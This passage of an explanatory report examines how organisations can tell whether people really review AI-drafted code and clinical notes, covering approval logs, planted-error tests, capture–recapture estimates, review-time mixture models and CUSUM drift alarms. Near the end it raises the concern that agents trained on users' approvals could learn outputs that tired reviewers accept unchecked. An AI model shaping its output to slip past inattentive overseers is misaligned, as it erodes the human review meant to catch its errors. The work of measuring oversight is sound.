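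Written comments are weaker evidence for the same reason. On October 14 one engineer approved eight related pull requests within ten minutes, each with a review of 459 to 870 characters. Reviews of that length were once fair evidence that the reviewer had engaged with the code. Now an agent may have drafted them, and the log can't show how closely the engineer checked the drafts.

Approvals that look identical can also take very different amounts of work. When someone changes the code after an approval, GitHub can cancel the approval and require a new one. One engineer described renewing an approval for unchanged code as "close to zero effort". The same engineer approved two other requests on the condition that someone fix a misleading figure, and GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals too.

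Both engineers said that review mattered most when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or boundary values. One found a test that failed in three of five runs on their own computer, although the automated checks had passed. GitHub does not record such runs unless the reviewer mentions them, so its logs may miss some of the most useful checking. These are only two people, and Manji is their manager, so their answers illustrate what a log can miss but don't show how often that happens.

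The problem extends beyond one startup. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung (2026) analysed 29,585 pull requests involving coding agents and notes that when automation carries out a merge, the log records what executed it but not who decided on it. Since September 2026, administrators have also been able to let GitHub's own reviewing agent approve changes (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is off by default, and an organisation that turns it on should count those approvals separately. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, accepting approvals only from people, and periodically asking reviewers what they read.

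### Reviews that leave no record

A log can also make review look rarer than it is. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects and found that 61% had no recorded review activity. They also compared agent-written and human-written requests in projects that had both. The table gives each group as a share of all requests in its column.

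| | Agent-written, all projects | Agent-written, projects with both | Human-written, projects with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Recorded review by agents only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Recorded review by at least one person | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

Duma and colleagues counted every request without comments as unreviewed, because they could not distinguish a change that a maintainer had read and silently approved from one that nobody had opened. The 61% in the first column may therefore include changes that someone read. The figure also depends heavily on the choice of projects, falling to 29% in those with both kinds of request.

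In the same projects, people left a recorded review on about 30% of requests, whether an agent or a person had written them, so the figures don't suggest that people neglect agents' code in particular. The comparison does not account for differences in the size or difficulty of the changes, so equal rates don't necessarily mean that people reviewed both kinds of request with the same care.

Counting comments would exaggerate how much people took part. Agents wrote 72% of the 39,122 review comments on agent-written requests. Of the 11,118 comments by people, 28% were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a formatting error, and 7% were commands to other automated tools. The remaining 65% included detailed criticism, but also thanks and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). An organisation that uses comments as evidence of human review should at least separate these groups.

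### Active but not following the work

People can produce a long record of activity without thinking much about what they approve. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, including students and working professionals, about times they had accepted its output without evaluating it carefully. Participants described prompting, approving actions and asking for fixes while paying attention only to whether the final result worked. One said even a long exchange could be mindless if the user's replies were mostly "yes", "no" or a complaint that something had failed. Another would ask an agent to build something, then try a few functions and carry on without reading the code.

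Some of them did this deliberately, because the task was unimportant or the tool had worked well before, while others noticed only afterwards. One participant started checking more carefully after an AI system cited an article that did not exist. These are a few people's recollections, so we can't tell from them how often such lapses happen, but the log of one could easily contain dozens of prompts and approvals.

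Participants suggested several signs of reduced attention, including short prompts, few follow-up questions and switching to something else while the agent worked. None of these is reliable, because someone who writes a short prompt may know exactly what to ask for, and someone who leaves the agent to work alone may still check the result thoroughly.

Dissanayake and colleagues recorded 36 programmers as they worked with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a hidden defect. Participants spent 62% of the task not typing when they found and fixed the defect, compared with 43% when they did not. Typing speed and cursor movement did not differ reliably between the two groups of tasks. Measuring review by keystrokes per minute would have missed the extra time without typing in the more successful reviews.

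## Testing the measures with planted errors

Acceptance rates, edit distance, time on document and logs don't show which drafts were wrong. To test whether reviewers miss more errors when they approve drafts quickly or without edits, a hospital can plant known errors in drafts and record which ones reviewers catch.

### How to run a test

The tester first chooses errors that resemble the AI system's own mistakes in kind and wording, ideally from an audit of real drafts. If the audit finds twice as many omissions as inventions, about two-thirds of the planted errors should be omissions, which the tester makes by deleting a sentence. The tester then inserts the errors at a known rate into randomly chosen drafts, so that no doctor or time of day gets an unusual share.

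The tester also needs to decide in advance what counts as a catch, because a doctor who shortens a note may delete a wrong sentence without noticing that it was wrong. Ghanem recommends including matched controls without flaws, which help estimate how often this happens. If doctors remove the wrong version of a sentence in 40% of notes and the correct version in 10%, up to a quarter of the apparent catches may be accidental.

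Finally, the software has to remove every planted error before anyone acts on the document, whether or not the reviewer caught it.

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes a careful version of this procedure. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. They gave each case a fictitious name and number and kept the results out of the official records. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only when they tried to file an abnormal report. All 14 had agreed in writing to take part, and none reported recognising an inserted case.

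### Eighteen replies to patients

In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics each review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors (PcMED Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors: a misspelt medicine, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, missed signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, mistaken for a stomach bug.

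The doctors missed two-thirds of the errors on average, and only one doctor dealt with all four. epocrates gives the number who failed to deal adequately with each error as 13 to 15 of the 20. But only 35% to 45% of the doctors sent each erroneous draft unedited. The rest of those who missed the error must have changed something else:

| What the doctor did with an erroneous draft | Doctors out of 20 |
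|---|---|
| Sent it unedited | 7 to 9 |
| Edited it but left the error in | 4 to 8 |
| Dealt with the error | 5 to 7 |

A hospital that counted every edit as a catch would have put the catch rate at 55% to 65%, when it was actually 25% to 35%. Roughly a third to three-fifths of the edited drafts still contained the error, so the share of edited drafts is only a ceiling on the catch rate.

The doctors' own opinions would have been an even worse guide. In a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI system's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

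The study, with 20 doctors and four errors, is too small to establish how often doctors in general miss errors. The doctors also knew that no patient would receive their replies, which may have made them less careful. But 22% of the drafts contained an error, and people usually find errors more easily when errors are common.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic planted one error per person in its study of permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study and being evaluated, not what was being evaluated. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

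Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command (95% confidence interval about 12% to 16%). The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The second comparison is less certain than the first because Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. Testers who reached their fiftieth prompt may have worked quickly and approved things readily from the start, in which case part of the fall reflects who was still being tested.

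Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands. Users of the real product refuse 3% of prompts. If the testers refused safe commands about as often, they were four or five times as likely to refuse the dangerous one, so they weren't all clicking blindly. On the same assumption, their 5% refusal rate for the dangerous command late in a long session was little higher than blind clicking would produce.

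Anthropic makes the product and used the result to justify replacing most permission prompts with its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, so a low human catch rate helped its case. The testers were working in a test environment and had none of their own projects at risk. A developer whose own files are at stake might read more carefully, although she might also be less alert than someone who knows she is being evaluated. The study is good evidence that people can miss an obviously dangerous command most of the time, but the catch rate for developers at work may not be 13.6%.

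### Calibrating time, edits and logs

Once a hospital has planted enough errors, it can sort them into bands by one of the passive measures and compare the catch rates across bands. This invented example sorts 300 planted errors by how long each draft was open relative to the time it would take to read at 400 words per minute.

| Time open | Planted errors | Caught | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
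| Less than the reading time | 100 | 12 | 6% to 20% |
| One to three times the reading time | 100 | 55 | 45% to 65% |
| More than three times the reading time | 100 | 62 | 52% to 72% |

This hospital has learned that very short reviews are poor, but it can't conclude that long reviews are better than medium ones, because the difference between 55 and 62 could easily be due to chance. The hospital would be sensible to follow up the quick approvals and stop ranking doctors by their average time.

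The hospital can also use the table to estimate the catch rate for ordinary drafts. If 20% of them fall into the first band, 50% into the second and 30% into the third, the estimate is 0.20 × 12% + 0.50 × 55% + 0.30 × 62%, or about 49%. This assumes that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones and equally common in all three bands.

Calibration can go wrong because catching an error changes the measures. A doctor who notices a wrong dose may open the medication list and type a correction, which adds a minute to the review. Her review then falls into a slower band because she caught the error, and the table makes slow reviews look better at catching errors than they are. Edits have the same problem, since the correction is itself an edit. One remedy is to count only edits elsewhere in the draft. Another is to compare each doctor's catch rate with her usual time and editing on drafts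 that had no planted error.

A study should report separately how well each log pattern predicts whether reviewers catch each kind of error. Suppose doctors who opened the medication list caught 70% of planted dose errors, and those who didn't caught 20%. Opening the list would be a useful sign that a doctor had checked the doses carefully, but not that the doctor would notice a missing symptom.

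The results also go out of date. Atlassian's readers spent longer on a polished proposal and found fewer of its flaws. If a hospital calibrated time on document using rough drafts, and a software update then made the drafts more fluent, the hospital could draw the wrong conclusion from how long reviewers spent on them.

### How many errors a test needs

Suppose a doctor catches seven of ten planted errors. The obvious estimate of her catch rate is 70%, but the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. She may miss most errors or hardly any. More planted errors narrow the range slowly:

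| Caught | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |
| 14 of 20 | 46% to 88% |
| 35 of 50 | 55% to 82% |
| 70 of 100 | 60% to 79% |

Even the doctor who dealt with all four errors in Biro's simulation could have a true catch rate as low as 40%.

Detecting a change takes more errors than one might expect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from *h*₁ to *h*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each period needs roughly

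*n* = 7.85 × [*h*₁(1 − *h*₁) + *h*₂(1 − *h*₂)] / (*h*₁ − *h*₂)²

planted errors. For a fall from 80% to 60%, this gives 7.85 × 0.40/0.04, or about 80 per period. For a fall from 80% to 70%, it gives about 290.

If one draft in 50 contained a planted error, a doctor who reviews 400 drafts a month would see eight planted errors a month and take ten months to reach 80. A team of ten such doctors would reach 80 in one month. Planted errors therefore work much better for measuring teams than individuals, unless the individuals review very many drafts. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* likewise recommends aggregating data before judging airport security staff.

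The formula treats planted errors as independent, so it gives too small a number if a few careless doctors account for most of the misses. When each doctor receives *m* errors and the outcomes for one doctor have a correlation of *r*, the number of errors needed grows by a factor of about 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With eight errors per doctor and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.7, so the team would need about 136 errors per period instead of 80. Testing the same doctors in both periods avoids much of this increase, because differences between doctors then largely cancel out.

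### A second reviewer instead

A hospital that doesn't want to plant errors can ask a second person to review the same drafts independently. Biologists estimate an animal population by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked animals in the next. Software engineers have applied this method, called capture–recapture, to defects since 1992, according to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

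Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 errors in a batch of drafts and the second finds ten, of which six are the same:

| | Second reviewer found it | Second reviewer missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer found it | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| First reviewer missed it | 4 | Unknown | |
| Total | 10 | | |

The second reviewer's ten errors serve as a test for the first, who found six of them, or 60%. If she also found 60% of all the errors, and she found 12, there must be about 20 in total. In general the estimate is

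*N* = *n*₁*n*₂/*m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers each reviewer found and *m* is the number they both found. Together they found 16 different errors, so about four escaped them both.

This estimate can be biased when the numbers are small. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated inspections of documents with 30 defects, covering 48 combinations of defect difficulty and inspector ability. They found that Chapman's corrected version of the estimate was the best guide to whether a document needed another inspection. Chapman's formula is (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, which gives 19.4 errors in the example. The 95% confidence interval extends to about 25, and the total can't be below the 16 errors already found, so the first reviewer's catch rate could be from about 48% to 75%.

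The method assumes that an error the first reviewer misses is no harder than average for the second. This is often false. If the drafts contain ten obvious errors and ten that neither reviewer could notice, both reviewers find the same ten. The formula then gives a total of ten, so each reviewer appears to have caught every error but caught only half. *Errors in visual search* reports experiments in which people missed clearly visible targets almost at random, but missed more of the faint ones consistently. Capture–recapture should therefore work better for lapses of attention than for errors that are hard to see.

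Anthropic's study allows a check of the formula, because the number of dangerous commands is known. The human testers and the automated check serve as the two reviewers. The testers caught 143 commands, the automated check caught 937, and 137 were caught by both. From these figures, the formula estimates a total of 978 commands, when there were 1,053. That estimate puts the testers' catch rate at 14.6%, about one percentage point too high. But it also implies that 35 commands escaped both reviewers, when 110 did. An organisation that used a human and an AI reviewer in this way could get a fair estimate of the catch rate while badly underestimating how many errors were left.

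The second reviewer has to work from the AI system's original draft, without seeing the first reviewer's changes. This roughly doubles the review work for each sampled draft, but it relies on errors the AI system actually made, so nobody has to plant one in a patient's note.

### Errors that look planted

Airport security already uses a version of planted errors. Many countries require airports to use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the system works well, the screener can't tell the added image from a real threat. The screener decides whether the bag contains a threat, then gets feedback. The airport records the screener's hit rate, the share of projected threats they find. At many airports under European rules, screeners whose hit rate is too low must retrain and pass a test before they return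 to work.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 of these images. After correcting for how they had chosen the images, the researchers found that 24% had a visible fault, such as a threat that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and 26% showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. At least one of these problems affected 34% of the images. The airport's hit rate was 88%, but if some threats are easy to recognise as fakes, the hit rate for real ones may be lower.

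The fault was often where the software placed the threat. A fault or an unlikely scenario appeared in 65% of images of loose items in a tray, compared with 8% of images of bags. A planted error in a medical note can be badly placed too. If someone changes a dose in the medication list but leaves the correct dose in the plan, a doctor may notice the contradiction without knowing which dose is right. A sentence in a different style from the rest of the draft would also stand out.

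A hospital can check for this by comparing planted errors with the AI system's own. Ghanem proposes dividing the share of the system's own errors that a reviewer misses by the share of independently planted errors that she misses. If an audit shows that doctors miss 60% of real errors and 30% of planted ones, the ratio is 2, and the planted errors make review look better than it is. Ghanem has not tested this on reviewers, and the audit has to find the real errors first, which is expensive. A single audit could still be worthwhile, because the hospital could then choose harder errors for later tests.

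Reviewers may also learn what the planted errors look like. If every test involves a wrong dose, doctors may start checking doses and neglect the rest of the note. This would raise the measured catch rate and possibly lower the real one. Riz à Porta and colleagues raise the same concern about screeners who look for image faults instead of weapons. Ghanem recommends keeping the set of planted errors secret and changing it regularly.

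### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss more targets when targets are rare, as Wolfe and colleagues (2005) established in a laboratory search task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

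Evans and colleagues found a similar difference among experts. The radiologists missed 30% of the 50 cancers when these were scattered through nine months of ordinary work. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in other ways, but argue that radiologists should if anything have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

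Planting errors at a high rate probably makes reviewers look better than they are. If 20% of test drafts are wrong but only 1% of ordinary drafts are, doctors may catch a much higher share of errors in the test than in their daily work. Evans and colleagues planted cancer cases slowly for this reason, but they still raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%. If 0.3% of a hospital's drafts had serious errors, planting an error in one of every 50 drafts would raise the share to about 2.3%, nearly eight times the natural rate.

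Planting errors can also improve the review it is meant to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a letter T among similar shapes. The T appeared in 10% of ordinary trials. When the researchers mixed 50 extra trials, each with a T and feedback, into 250 ordinary ones, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, with hardly any more false alarms. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, people improved mainly at finding the kind that appeared most often in the extra trials. If this carries over to notes, planting wrong doses may help doctors find other wrong doses but not missing symptoms.

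Planting many errors may also lead reviewers to raise more false alarms and work more slowly. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), Chen and Howe added so many extra targets that 44% of images contained one. In their test with simulated tumours, people found more of the real targets but raised more false alarms, and they told targets from other images about as well as with two independent readers. In their first experiment, with letters, people took 22.8 seconds to decide that an image had no target, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading.

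All of these experiments used images, and searching an image for a letter T, unlike reading a note, requires no knowledge of a patient. But inattention is a plausible cause of misses in both tasks, and Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, blame it for most misses of rare targets. A hospital that mainly wants to measure review should plant errors rarely and withhold feedback until the test is over. One that wants to keep doctors alert could plant errors more often and give feedback at once, but should not treat the resulting catch rate as typical of ordinary work.

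### Planting errors in live medical work

A planted error can harm a patient if no one catches it. Evans and colleagues avoided this by inventing the patients, which is possible in radiology because the reader usually hasn't met the person in the image. It could also work for a shared inbox, where a clinician answers messages from patients she doesn't know. It can't work for a visit note, because the doctor would know at once that she never saw the patient.

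Planted errors are harder to make safe in a real patient's note. Software can hold the note after the doctor signs it and restore the original text before it enters the record. But by then the doctor may have acted on the error, for instance by reading a false dose aloud to the patient or ordering a test. She may also have relied on the error elsewhere in the note, and those parts would still be wrong after the software restored the original text. A hospital would have to limit such tests to errors that can do little harm in a few minutes, which would exclude the errors it most needs to know about.

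For serious errors, a simulation like Biro's is safer than planting them in real drafts. But the doctors know that it is a test, so they may read more carefully than usual or less carefully, and the hospital learns more about their ability to catch errors than about how often they catch them on a busy afternoon. A second review of real drafts, with no planted errors, avoids both problems if the reviewer finishes before anyone relies on the note, or if the hospital promptly corrects any errors found later.

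Software teams can plant errors more easily because they can put a defect in a proposed change and block that change from merging, or alter the text of a prompt without altering the command, as Anthropic did. They still need to make sure nobody copies the faulty code into other work before the test ends.

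## Tracking a shift from full review to spot-checking

A hospital can plant only a few errors, but its software records the time, edits and approval of every draft. These records are better suited than planted errors to weekly monitoring for drift, a gradual, undeclared fall in review depth. They can show that a team has started to work differently and that an audit would be worthwhile, but not how well people are checking.

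### Is there enough time to read everything?

An organisation can work out whether full review is even possible before it looks at anyone's behaviour. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives the condition as

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

where *V* is now the number of drafts in a period, *L* is the time it takes to review one properly, and *C* is the reviewer time available. The coverage ratio is *C*/(*VL*). If it is below one, reviewers must leave some drafts unread or check each one less thoroughly.

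Suppose five doctors each have 40 minutes a day to check drafts, or 200 minutes in total. They receive 100 drafts a day, and a proper review takes three minutes, so reviewing them all would take 300 minutes. The ratio of available time to required time is 0.67, so they can fully review at most two-thirds of the drafts, even if they spend no time on the rest. If they skim the others for 15 seconds each, they have to skim at least 37. With 200 drafts and the same staff, the ratio falls to 0.33 and they have to skim at least 73%.

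The result depends on a realistic value for *L*, which the hospital can estimate by timing a few doctors as they check every statement in a sample of drafts. If the hospital used the current average review time instead, a team that already skims would seem to have plenty of capacity.

If a team's review capacity is 1.5 times its load, and the load grows by 30% a year with no new staff, the load will exceed capacity after ln(1.5)/ln(1.3) years, or about a year and a half. Naito calculates that doubling the team's capacity would delay this by only 2.6 years at that growth rate. The argument applies best where nothing limits the number of submissions, as in patent offices. Naito excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because the caseload limits the volume. The number of visits similarly limits how many visit notes a clinic can produce, but coding agents have no such limit.

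Organisations may not notice when review becomes overloaded, because they see only the errors that somebody catches. Suppose a team reviews 100 drafts a week, 10% of drafts contain an error, and the team catches 60% of those errors. It catches six errors and misses four. If the number of drafts doubles and the catch rate halves, the team still catches six errors a week but misses 14.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, with separate limits for different levels of risk. When the load exceeds the limit, the organisation should slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. The report also suggests testing how many known errors reviewers catch with ample time and how many under their normal load. The difference directly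 estimates how many more errors they miss because of the load.

A ratio above one shows only that reviewers could read everything. Finding out whether they do requires looking at how long individual reviews take.

### Why averages hide skimming

Suppose a full review takes exactly 180 seconds and a skim takes 15. As skims become more common, the mean and median change very differently:

| Share of reviews that are skims | Mean | Median |
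|---|---|---|
| 10% | 164 seconds | 180 seconds |
| 40% | 114 seconds | 180 seconds |
| 60% | 81 seconds | 15 seconds |

If every full review took the same time, skims could rise from 10% to 40% of reviews without changing the median time. The median would drop sharply once skims passed half. Real reviews vary in length, so the change would be more gradual. If full reviews had a standard deviation of 20 seconds, the median would fall from about 177 to 161 seconds as skims rose from 10% to 40%. A manager could easily mistake this decline for doctors getting used to the software.

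The mean review time changes sooner but is ambiguous. An average of 114 seconds could mean that doctors skim 40% of drafts and read the rest as before, or that they review every draft in slightly under two minutes. A histogram of review times would distinguish these cases, because it would have two peaks in the first case and one in the second.

### Estimating the share of skims

A two-group mixture model turns the histogram into an estimate. It treats each review time as coming from either a fast group or a slow group, so the overall distribution is

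*f*(*t*) = π·*g*₁(*t*) + (1 − π)·*g*₂(*t*)

where *g*₁ and *g*₂ describe the fast and slow groups, and π is the share of reviews in the fast group. Review times usually have a long upper tail, so it is sensible to work with their logarithms.

The computer starts from a guess. Suppose it guesses that 40% of reviews are fast, with typical times of 15 and 180 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale in both groups. It then calculates how likely each review is to belong to the fast group:

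| Review time | Probability of belonging to the fast group |
|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 100% |
| 40 seconds | 90% |
| 60 seconds | 14% |
| 150 seconds | 0% |
| 200 seconds | 0% |

The average of these probabilities, 41%, becomes the new estimate of π. The computer also updates the typical time and spread of each group, weighting every review by its probability of belonging to that group. It repeats both steps until the figures stop changing. In practice, this method needs hundreds of reviews, not five. With 200 reviews and well-separated groups, an estimated share of 20% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Few doctors review that many drafts in a week, so a hospital could estimate the typical times from the whole team's reviews and estimate only the share separately for each doctor.

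The model will divide almost any data into two groups, even if everyone works the same way, so an analyst should check that two groups fit clearly better than one. The fast group may also consist of short or familiar drafts, and the slow group will include skims interrupted by a phone call. An analyst should call the fast group "skims" only if an audit or planted errors show that reviewers catch fewer errors in it.

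### Comparing like with like

Before fitting the model, the hospital can adjust for the length of each draft by dividing the actual review time by the expected time. Suppose doctors took 30 seconds plus a quarter of a second for each new word during a period of careful review. A draft with 600 new words should take 180 seconds, and one with 200 should take 80. A 60-second review is 33% of the expected time for the longer draft and 75% for the shorter one, so it looks like a skim only for the longer draft.

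The expected time should also depend on the type of draft and its difficulty, but some adjustments would hide the drift. If the hospital measured difficulty by the number of edits, a doctor who stopped correcting drafts would seem to be receiving easier ones. If it adjusted for workload, it would treat skimming on busy days as normal. The hospital should measure difficulty by things the reviewer can't affect, such as the number of medicines the patient takes.

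Editing habits differ so much that each reviewer's figures are best compared with that person's own earlier ones. The baseline period has to stay fixed, because a baseline recalculated from the latest three months will shift along with a slow decline and hide it. Starting the baseline on the first day is also risky, because doctors are still learning to use the software. A serious limitation of a personal baseline is that it can't identify a doctor who has skimmed from the start, since that doctor's figures will show no change.

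### Raising an alarm

Weekly figures jump around, and a slow decline may never produce a single striking week. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses so that a persistent one becomes visible. If *x*ₜ is the share of skims in week *t*, the running total is

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

and the chart raises an alarm when *S*ₜ exceeds a limit *b*. The reference value *k* is usually halfway between the normal level and the level the organisation wants to detect. Taking the maximum with zero stops a long run of good weeks from building up credit that would delay a later alarm.

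Suppose a doctor reviews 50 drafts a week and normally skims 10%, and the hospital wants to know if this rises to 20%. It sets *k* at 15 percentage points and *b* at 10:

| Week | Share of skims, *x*ₜ (%) | *x*ₜ − 15 | Running total, *S*ₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | −7 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | −5 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | +1 | 1 |
| 5 | 14 | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | 18 | +3 | 3 |
| 7 | 18 | +3 | 6 |
| 8 | 22 | +7 | 13 (alarm) |

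A conventional chart, with its limit set three standard deviations above normal (about 23% here), would not have raised an alarm in any week. If the share jumped to 20% and stayed there, the CUSUM would raise an alarm after about three weeks on average.

With these settings, a doctor whose true share stayed at 10% would cause a false alarm about once in ten years. A hospital that followed 50 such doctors would still get one about every ten weeks. The calculation assumes reviews are independent, but skims probably cluster on busy days, so false alarms would be more frequent in practice. An alarm is therefore a reason to examine some of the doctor's recent drafts, but it doesn't establish that she has stopped reading them.

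### Reading several measures together

A change in one measure usually has several possible explanations, and a second measure can rule some of them out. Mitchell and colleagues propose watching for three patterns in how people oversee AI agents:

- **Time:** reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or don't get longer as the agent's work becomes more complex.
- **Overrides:** people disagree with the agent less often over time, or as its work becomes more complex.
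- **Evidence-seeking:** people don't ask for more information when the stakes rise.

This position paper doesn't test how well these signals identify poor review. It suggests that a decline in overrides points to growing acquiescence rather than a better agent. This inference is weak over several months, because the agent may well have improved. It is stronger within a single afternoon, when the model usually stays the same and the reviewer gets tired.

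The table adds some patterns from edits and logs, with competing explanations of each.

| Pattern | If people are checking less | Other explanations | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| More drafts approved unchanged, in less time | Reviewers are skimming | Drafts are better or shorter | Audit the original drafts; compare time per new word |
| Time no longer rises with length | Every draft gets a quick glance | The extra text is standard wording | Count only new words |
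| Edits confined to the opening | Reviewers stop partway through | The AI system makes most of its errors there | Audit the later sections |
| Sources no longer opened | Reviewers rely on the draft alone | The software now shows the source beside the draft | Check when the interface changed |
| Rejections fall during a session | Reviewers are tired | Reviewers deal with doubtful drafts first | Present drafts in random order |
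| Fewer questions about high-stakes drafts | Reviewers have stopped investigating | Drafts now include the evidence people used to request | Compare drafts with and without that evidence |

The first pattern is the most common worry and the hardest to interpret, but the size of the drop in review time can help. A better draft needs less correcting but takes about as long to read. Suppose a typical review used to take 150 seconds of reading and 30 seconds of typing. Perfect drafts would remove the typing, but the review would still take 150 seconds. If the time falls to 60 seconds, people must be reading less of the text, reading it faster or reading it somewhere else.

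A hospital can make this comparison directly by tracking the time doctors spend on drafts they don't edit. These reviews involve no typing, so better drafts should hardly change how long they take unless the drafts also become shorter or easier to read. The comparison is imperfect because the unedited drafts will now include some that would once have needed a correction.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest checking whether an agent's style changes as its user tires, for instance by becoming more confident or easier to skim. They worry that developers may train agents on users' approvals, which would reward outputs that tired people accept. The drafts and the reviewers can therefore change at the same time. The organisation should at least record the date of every change to the model, its instructions and the review screen, and check whether an alarm follows one of these changes.

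### Declared sampling and undeclared drift

Spot-checking can also be a policy. An organisation may decide that some work doesn't need a human reader, write down which work, and use the time elsewhere. Its logs may look the same as those of a team that has stopped reading everything without saying so, so a monitor has to compare what people do with the written policy.

Software companies have described both situations. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reported that customers' developers were stretched thin and that many pull requests "get skims rather than deep reads". The skimming doesn't seem to have been a deliberate choice.

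By October, Anthropic had an explicit policy for reviewing the code of its own coding agent, about 90% of which Claude writes. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026) describes moving most of the reading to machines. AI agents look for bugs in every pull request, and a separate security review follows. An AI classifier then rates the risk of the change and determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it. The goal is for most pull requests to merge with at most one human involved, who can be the author. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post about the process, reports that changes to billing, the automatic updater and the files that control automated tests always need a person, and that an agent's approval never counts as a human one.

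The team tracks human approvals per pull request, human comments and the time each change waits for a person. A fall in approvals and comments would be a warning in an organisation that promised full review, but here it is intended. As a safeguard, reverts (changes that somebody later undoes) and incidents must not increase. Between June and September, merges more than doubled, and the share that the team later reverted fell by more than 40%.

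Those figures are encouraging, but they don't isolate the effect of less human reading, because the models and automated checks may also have improved. The number of reverts can also rise while the share of merges reverted falls. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, total reverts would have risen by 20%. A revert happens only when somebody notices a problem, so the measure can miss a security flaw that nobody has found yet.

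The automated reviewers may share blind spots too, since they all run on Claude. In paddo's own projects, AI models from other companies did 51 reviews of code that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 found a serious bug. The count is rough because the serious bugs came from only about ten changes, one large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews, and some of the bugs entered the code after Claude's review.

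Anthropic's policy sorts changes by risk and, as Wang describes it, does not select them at random. Adding a random sample would let reviewers estimate how many errors the unread work contains. Suppose a company receives 1,000 drafts, reads all 100 high-risk ones, and reads a random fifth of the other 900. It reads 280 drafts in full and leaves 720 unread. If four of the 180 sampled drafts contain an error, then about 16 of the unread drafts probably do too, with a plausible range of 4 to 40. A reviewer who skims whatever looks safe can't make this estimate, because the drafts she reads in full aren't representative of the rest.

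The monitor can also measure drift as the gap between the estimated share of full reviews and the share expected under the policy, which is 28% in this example. If the mixture model puts only 15% of reviews in the slow group, people are probably reading less than the policy requires.

Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, the documentation for a tool that enforces such policies on GitHub, shows what a declaration can look like. The policy is a file in the code repository. Each rule names the files it covers, the number of people who must approve a change, and its purpose. Because the file's history shows when anyone changed a rule, an auditor can tell whether reading less was a decision or a habit. The tool also has an observe mode, which reports what the policy would decide without enforcing it.

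A written policy can still allow more than intended. The documentation warns that if a rule requires one person, the author can be that person, so nobody else has to look. If it requires nobody, a change written by a bot can merge before any human has seen it. A company should therefore also count the changes that merged with no human reader other than the author, and check whether the total matches what it expected.

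Some organisations can't adopt a sampling policy. A hospital that follows NHS England's guidance on AI scribes, for example, can't choose to read one note in five and sign the rest. Where sampling is allowed, the record should distinguish drafts that a person read from those that passed unread under the policy, so that nobody mistakes a signature for evidence of review.

### When reviewers are judged by the figures

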